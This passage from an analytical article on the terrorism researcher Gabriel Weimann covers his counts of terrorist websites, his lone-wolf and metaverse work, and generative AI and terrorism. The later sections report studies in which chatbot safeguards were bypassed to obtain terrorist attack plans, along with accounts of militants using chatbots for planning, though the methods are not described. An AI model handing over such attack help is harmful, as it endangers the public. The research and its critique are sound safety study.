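| January 2014 | more than 9,800 | Weimann's later slides |

The slides come from a talk Weimann gave at the Wilson Center. They cite the 2002 article for the figure of 12 and the first USIP report for the figure of 2,650, but neither figure appears in the publication cited for it. Even the count of 16 depends on what one treats as a separate site. The article's appendix lists 21 addresses for 1998, some of which were probably copies of the same pages.

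The definition also seems to have widened. The 4,800 sites very likely include some run by supporters, as the 2004 count did, although USIP described them as "operated by terrorist organizations" when it announced the book in 2006, and Weimann told Technology Review that he counted only organizations on the State Department's list. In 2004 he had put the number of active terrorist organizations at a little over forty, so each would have had to run about a hundred sites on average.

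The search also grew from one language to more than 20, and a wider search finds more sites. Groups also kept changing addresses, and if the database counted each new address as a new site, the total would rise even if the number online at any one time did not. Boyraz (2016), in *Terrorism in Cyberspace*, describes about 10,000 sites observed over some 15 years, which sounds like a running total, but the slides give the figure for a single month.

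The growth was real, since no change of definition could plausibly turn a few dozen sites into thousands. But the figures don't give a precise rate. The rise to 4,800 is 400-fold from 12 sites and 300-fold from 16, and both calculations compare a narrow count with a much broader one.

### *Terrorism in Cyberspace*

Weimann's next book on the subject, published in 2015, covers terrorists' move from websites to social media and their appeals to particular groups of people. The Wilson Center, its co-publisher, says that he analyzed content from more than 9,800 terrorist websites. *Social media a key element for terror groups* (Lever, 2014) reports on a related study in which Weimann found terrorist groups moving to YouTube, Twitter, Facebook and Instagram.

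Social media made the number of websites a poorer measure of a group's reach. A group with one site and 5,000 Twitter accounts may reach more people than a group with 50 sites. Accounts and videos are harder to count than sites because supporters copy them and companies delete them.

One trend the book describes is narrowcasting, or aiming different messages at small, defined audiences such as children or women. In 2002 Weimann and Tsfati distinguished three broad audiences: supporters, the enemy public and outsiders. By 2006 Weimann was describing groups with as many as 20 audiences. Hamas and Hezbollah offered children online war games, and al-Qaeda and its affiliates had websites for women.

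The book's boldest claim is about "lone wolves", people who carry out attacks without belonging to an organization. In his article *Lone Wolves in Cyberspace*, Weimann argued that they are not really alone. He went further in an essay that Columbia University Press posted under the heading *Terrorism in Cyberspace* to promote the book, writing that all such attackers belong to "virtual wolf packs" and that others online often recruit, train and direct them.

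Some of his examples fit the idea of a pack better than others. Elton Simpson, who with another gunman attacked a contest for cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, in 2015, fits it well. He regularly exchanged messages on Twitter with Islamic State members and supporters, one of whom had suggested the contest as a target ten days before the attack. The brothers who bombed the 2013 Boston Marathon are a weaker fit. They had downloaded jihadist writings and learned from the internet how to make their bomb, but reading such material does not make someone a member of a group. The essay names nobody online who directed them, and the younger brother seems to have been influenced largely by the older one.

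Weimann argued from the metaphor that, because these people talk online, police can find them before they attack. In 2011 such tracking led to the arrest of Jose Pimentel, who was planning pipe-bomb attacks in New York and New Jersey after reading al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire*. But these are all cases in which the trail led to a plot. To know how useful such trails are, we would also need to know how many people read the same magazine, or wrote similar posts, and never planned anything. If they far outnumber the attackers, most of the people police pick out this way will be harmless, which makes the harm to civil liberties a central question.

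Weimann borrowed the idea of "noise" from communication theory, where it means anything that interferes with a message, to discuss countermeasures. He and Katharina von Knop had applied it to terrorism in a 2008 article. Governments could disrupt terrorists' messages or compete with them, as well as remove them. The book also considers the "war of narratives" and, like its predecessor, ends by discussing civil liberties.

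Weimann later applied his method to parts of the internet that are harder to search. In 2016 he wrote about terrorists on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. He and Natalie Masri examined extremist videos on TikTok, and in 2023 he turned to hate on the messaging app TamTam. In 1998 he could start with a list of organizations and look for each one's site. Researchers studying an app usually start with search terms or known channels, so their sample depends more on where they begin, and they cannot easily tell what share of the material it covers.

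### Reception

*Terror on the Internet* attracted attention outside academia. In the *New York Times*, Robert Worth credited Weimann with tracking terrorist websites "long before most analysts were aware of the problem", and *The Economist* also reviewed the book. James Fallows of *The Atlantic* later called it "influential", though in a series about books by friends.

Some of the other praise also came from people connected to Weimann. USIP's page for the book quotes the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman, who was one of Weimann's co-authors on a 2005 paper about jihadist websites. Bruce Hoffman, who wrote the foreword to *Terrorism in Cyberspace*, and Jane Harman, who headed the center that co-published it, both praised that book. Independent reviewers were also favorable. In *Foreign Affairs*, Lawrence Freedman called the second book a "disturbing compendium" of terrorists' techniques,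 and David Mair, writing for H-Diplo, singled out the chapter on how terrorist groups argue with one another online.

The more critical reviewers thought Weimann was better at collecting facts than at explaining them. Jackson compared *Terror on the Internet* to a research report and thought journalists would recognize much of it from their own files. Brian McKenna, in *Sinister links to a deadly network* (Times Higher Education, 2006), found the book well grounded but complained of loose ends. For instance, McKenna wanted an example to support the claim that Hamas hides military instructions inside image files. McKenna admired the chapter on cyberterrorism, but had spoken to at least one former senior intelligence officer who would dispute how readily Weimann dismissed the threat.

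McKenna mainly objected that the book says too little about the people who look at the sites, such as whether young people are more easily persuaded when they sit alone in front of a screen, or whether the internet appeals especially to those who believe in conspiracies. Coding websites cannot answer either question. Tsfati and Weimann had conceded in 2002 that they could not identify the sites' users or estimate how many there were. Some sites displayed visitor counters, with totals from a few hundred to 200,000, but the counts were unreliable.

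Technology Review had asked Weimann a similar question in the interview earlier in 2006, about how anyone could measure the effect of terrorist websites. He pointed to terrorists' own testimony that the internet was useful, the many known cases of online messages leading people to join or give money, and the growth in the number of sites.

The known cases are the strongest evidence, because they show that online messages can matter to some people, though not how often. Terrorists' testimony shows what they believed, and they may have been wrong. The growth in sites is weaker evidence still, because websites were so easy to set up. In the same interview, Weimann said that most of his first-year students could do it. A group therefore had little reason to stop running a site, even if it achieved nothing.

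Terrorist sites sometimes appear to draw large audiences. In May 2004 a Malaysian company shut down an al-Qaeda site showing the beheading of the American Nicholas Berg because heavy traffic to it was harming the company's other customers. But the traffic does not show how many visitors were sympathizers rather than people who were curious or horrified.

An experiment like Weimann's own on hijacking reports could measure how terrorists' online material affects people's opinions. But researchers would have to show participants material designed to recruit them, which is much harder to justify than showing students newspaper reports.

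## How he came to study AI, and what he says about it

For twenty-five years, Weimann's research on the internet started from material that terrorists had already put there. In 2023 he began to publish on what they might do next, first with virtual worlds and then with generative AI. Instead of saved web pages, he had to use forecasts and tests of chatbots, which show only what a group might be able to do.

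### Terrorism in the metaverse

"Metaverse" is a name for shared, three-dimensional virtual worlds where people meet as avatars, or digital figures, often using headsets. Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021 to pursue the idea. In *The Metaverse and Terrorism* (2023), Weimann and Roy Dimant, a graduate student at Reichman University and an intern at ICT, considered how terrorists might use such worlds.

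Weimann and Dimant had almost no cases to study, so they searched academic papers and reports by bodies such as Europol and the World Economic Forum for dangers that others had foreseen. They sorted these into eight groups: recruitment, planning attacks, training, new virtual targets, disinformation, desensitization to violence, fundraising, and financial crime.

They thought the metaverse would be more persuasive than social media because of "presence", the feeling of dealing with other people directly, and "embodiment", the feeling that an avatar is one's own body. In one scenario, borrowed from earlier writers, a resurrected Osama bin Laden meets followers in a virtual rose garden. In another, extremists re-enact the September 11 attacks during an online memorial service.

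Terrorists had taken up websites, social media and messaging apps in turn, so Weimann and Dimant found it "reasonable to assume" that they would try the metaverse too. But that list leaves out any technologies terrorists ignored. Warnings collected from many reports also add less support than they seem to, because several of the eight groups draw on the same few sources.

The best argument for studying a threat this early is that it can help companies build safer platforms before terrorists use them, which was the aim, as The Media Line explained. Changing a finished system is harder than designing it well from the start, so Weimann and Dimant wanted police and civil society groups to talk to developers early, and police officers to gain experience in virtual worlds.

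They also wanted platforms to verify users' identities before letting them in. This is hard to reconcile with Weimann's warning in 2004 that authoritarian governments would misuse tools for tracking people online. The article calls for a balance between security and human rights, but does not explain how identity checks would preserve that balance.

The Media Line also cited a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026, which now looks far too high. Weimann and Dimant were more cautious. They reported serious doubts about whether the metaverse would succeed, and noted that excitement about AI, the subject of Weimann's next study, had already overtaken it.

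### The 2024 study of chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. Companies give the chatbots safeguards meant to make them refuse harmful requests. In *Generating Terror*, Weimann, Pack and colleagues (2024) tested whether these safeguards would stop a terrorist. The article appeared in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point. Weimann's five co-authors were interns at ICT.

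They found that the safeguards of the chatbots then available often failed. Newer systems have since replaced those chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how often safeguards fail today, but they do still fail. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government. The office's investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from all four of the leading chatbots they tried.

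Such tests show only whether a chatbot will answer, not whether the answer would make an attack more likely to succeed. To do that, the answer would have to be correct, give the attackers information they could not easily find elsewhere, and be something they could carry out.

Weimann called the study "one of the most alarming" of his career, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews. He reported the failures to the companies concerned, but many did not reply. In a later interview with The Media Line, which Ynetnews also published as *Terrorists exploit AI for propaganda and operations*, he said that generative AI is so easy to use that even his grandchildren use it, and that its safeguards are almost as easy to defeat. He had trained eight students, none of them technical experts, and all eight got past the safeguards.

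In 2004, Weimann complained that officials and journalists were preoccupied with cyberterrorism. The tone had changed by 2024, when The Jewish Press (2024), in its report on the new study, quoted a warning that AI was making the threat of cyberattacks and espionage more pervasive. The two positions are compatible. One of his reasons for doubting the threat in 2004 was that terrorists seemed to lack the necessary skills, and that reason becomes weaker if AI can supply some of them.

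### "Generative AI and Terrorism"

Weimann's fullest treatment of the subject is his chapter "Generative AI and Terrorism", published in 2025 in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*. Philipp Hacker edited the collection, though The Jewish Press, which summarized the chapter before it came out, called the collection Weimann's "forthcoming book".

The chapter covers the use of generative AI for propaganda, disinformation, recruitment, and planning attacks. When he wrote it, the evidence was stronger for some of these uses than for others.

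The evidence was strongest for propaganda. Weimann cited online manuals on using AI for propaganda, a group linked to al-Qaeda that announced AI workshops, and an Islamic State guide to using chatbots securely. These examples show that the groups were interested in AI and wanted their supporters to learn to use it, but not how much material they went on to produce.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives evidence that terrorists have actually used AI. After attacks in Moscow and in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in 2024, Islamic State's Afghan branch or its supporters released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. One advantage is that the police cannot identify or arrest such a presenter.

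Disinformation is harder to separate from propaganda. Weimann told The Media Line that terrorists' use of AI to make fake news and deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings, was "already happening". The synthetic newsreaders are only partial evidence of this, since a fake presenter can read out a true claim of responsibility. The greater fear is of a convincing recording of something that never happened, released when the public is frightened and facts are scarce. False claims can also spread at such times without AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, people online wrongly named a missing student as a suspect.

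Recruitment by chatbot was mostly a fear. Weimann worried that groups could reach far more possible recruits by automating conversations with them. CSIS mentions a guide to using chatbots to radicalize people, reportedly from a group affiliated with al-Qaeda, but the guide doesn't show that the method worked.

Weimann's own early research gives some reason to doubt that making more videos, more cheaply, would produce many more recruits. In the kibbutz he studied, most influence passed between people with strong ties, and making more videos does not create such ties. A chatbot could be different, because it answers questions, remembers grievances and is always available. People already use chatbots for companionship, and CSIS suggests that their role in radicalization may be AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism. If chatbots influence people more like friends than like broadcasts,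 Weimann's fear is much better founded.

The chapter's discussion of planning relied heavily on the tests of chatbots, which showed that terrorists could get help from them but not that any had. The evidence on planning has changed the most since he wrote.

### His remedies

Weimann divides his proposals into offensive and defensive measures. On the offensive side, security agencies would use AI to find terrorists and their supporters, disrupt their propaganda, and predict attacks based on historical records, social media and other intelligence.

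Finding supporters' posts is the more realistic of these aims, because a system has many examples to learn from. Predicting who will attack is much harder, because attackers are rare. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 100 would-be attackers, and a system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand would be right. Few real systems are likely to be that accurate. CSIS also warns that officials may trust a computer's output even when the evidence behind it is weak.

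On the defensive side, Weimann wants governments to regulate generative AI with three aims:

- to improve understanding of the systems and their risks
- to promote practices that reduce abuse
- to create incentives for companies and enforce the rules

In the Media Line interview he added that governments could reward companies that deal with risks early. He called for the public and private sectors to cooperate, as he and Dimant had for the metaverse.

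Rewards make sense if, as Weimann believes, companies underinvest in safety because it earns them little. But rules for companies work best when a company runs the system and can change it. People can download many models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can no longer supervise their use. CSIS counted nearly 369,000 text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, and noted that independent developers had little incentive to include safeguards.

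The law also has limits when the harm is indirect. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, accepted that AI-generated falsehoods could feed hostility and eventually violence, but he thought the link was too indirect for terrorism legislation to have a role, Computer Weekly reported. Weimann's proposal avoids part of this problem because it would regulate the companies that make the tools as well as the people who misuse them.

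### Public warnings and the 2026 study

In the chapter, Weimann called the AI revolution "no less significant than the Industrial Revolution" and worried that society was unprepared for it. He told The Media Line that earlier communication technologies developed gradually, but the internet, social media and AI arrived so quickly that companies could not fix weaknesses before others exploited them. He also blamed the profit motive, saying that companies answer to shareholders who want a return.

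Weimann says that society is unprepared, including regulators, technology companies and the police. His tests support this claim about the companies, at least for the systems he examined. The tests did not measure the readiness of the police, which depends on such things as training, staff and legal powers. Regulators' readiness would also have to be studied directly.

In 2026 Weimann returned to the kind of evidence he knew best, a group's own posts. *The Handala hacker group*, a June notice from his university, Reichman University, announced a study he did with Daniel Haberfeld, head of ICT's Cyberterrorism Desk. The study was about hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, not generative AI. They analyzed more than 200 of the group's posts from 2023 to 2026, using both close reading and language-processing software.

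They concluded that Handala uses cyberattacks mainly to wage psychological warfare against Israel. The group hints at an attack, reveals it, and then gradually releases the stolen information to keep the public's attention. This is clearly similar to the theater of terror, with a data breach in place of a hijacking. Handala also increasingly targets well-known people. These included former prime minister Naftali Bennett, according to Ynetnews' *Iran's hackers want to break into Israelis' minds, not just their systems*.

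The source material is biased toward this conclusion, however, because hackers write posts to be read. A study of posts will find a lot of publicity and may miss secret operations. Weimann and Haberfeld partly allowed for this by warning against assuming that Handala cannot do serious damage.

### How much does generative AI change terrorism?

Researchers disagree about how important extremists' use of AI is. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele describes two opposing views, one of them deeply alarmed. Weimann is closer to the alarmed view, though most of his specific claims are about what terrorists could do with AI.

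In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", because terrorist groups are usually cautious about technology. A failed experiment can waste scarce money or expose members to the police. Simple methods also already work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. AI can organize information for an inexperienced attacker, but it cannot provide nerve, trusted accomplices or practice. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, though they add that even small improvements can lead to deaths.

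According to a more skeptical article that CSIS also quotes, fears about terrorists and AI often come from imagining the worst, not from seeing what terrorists have done. The article points out that terrorists must compete for attention with everyone else who can now produce endless material. It also mentions earlier alarms, including the one over cyberterrorism, which Weimann himself had treated with similar skepticism in 2004.

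The strongest evidence against the skeptics comes from Nigeria. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement, and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. Mohammed (2026) reported in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the study rests mainly on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, they described using AI at every stage of their operations, from preparing a mission to reviewing it afterward. For example, they asked AI how to get past the trenches that protected military bases.

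Juelich concluded that terrorists' adoption of AI had been "significantly underestimated in both scope and character", according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine adds that the interviewees, who included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, were last involved with the groups in 2024. They were therefore using chatbots of roughly the same generation as those Weimann and his interns tested, and some were apparently already doing what the tests suggested terrorists could do.

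Former members may exaggerate, misremember or repeat what they heard from others, and interviews with 27 of them cannot show how common a practice was across the movement. Interviewing many of them more than once helps the researcher check whether their accounts stay consistent. It is harder to establish what difference AI made, because a commander may sincerely credit a chatbot for an attack that would have succeeded anyway.

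Court cases and police investigations provide another kind of evidence. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, a separate body from Weimann's ICT, examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. CSIS describes another case, in which Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about making explosive devices from both YouTube and ChatGPT.

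These cases are good evidence that terrorists have used AI for planning, but weaker evidence that AI has made terrorism more dangerous. People use chatbots for all sorts of tasks, so police will find them in the histories of more and more suspects, just as they find search engines. The Delhi suspect allegedly used both, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot added. A better test would be whether plots that used AI got further or did more harm than similar plots that didn't.

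The debate has mostly gone on without reference to Weimann. The text of the CSIS brief does not mention him, and the skeptical article it quotes cites his 2024 study only in its notes. In a statement about the Boko Haram study, Juelich criticized the habit of treating the threat as hypothetical but did not name anyone. Weimann's view that terrorists would use chatbots to plan attacks is also compatible with CSIS's view that the resulting change will be gradual.
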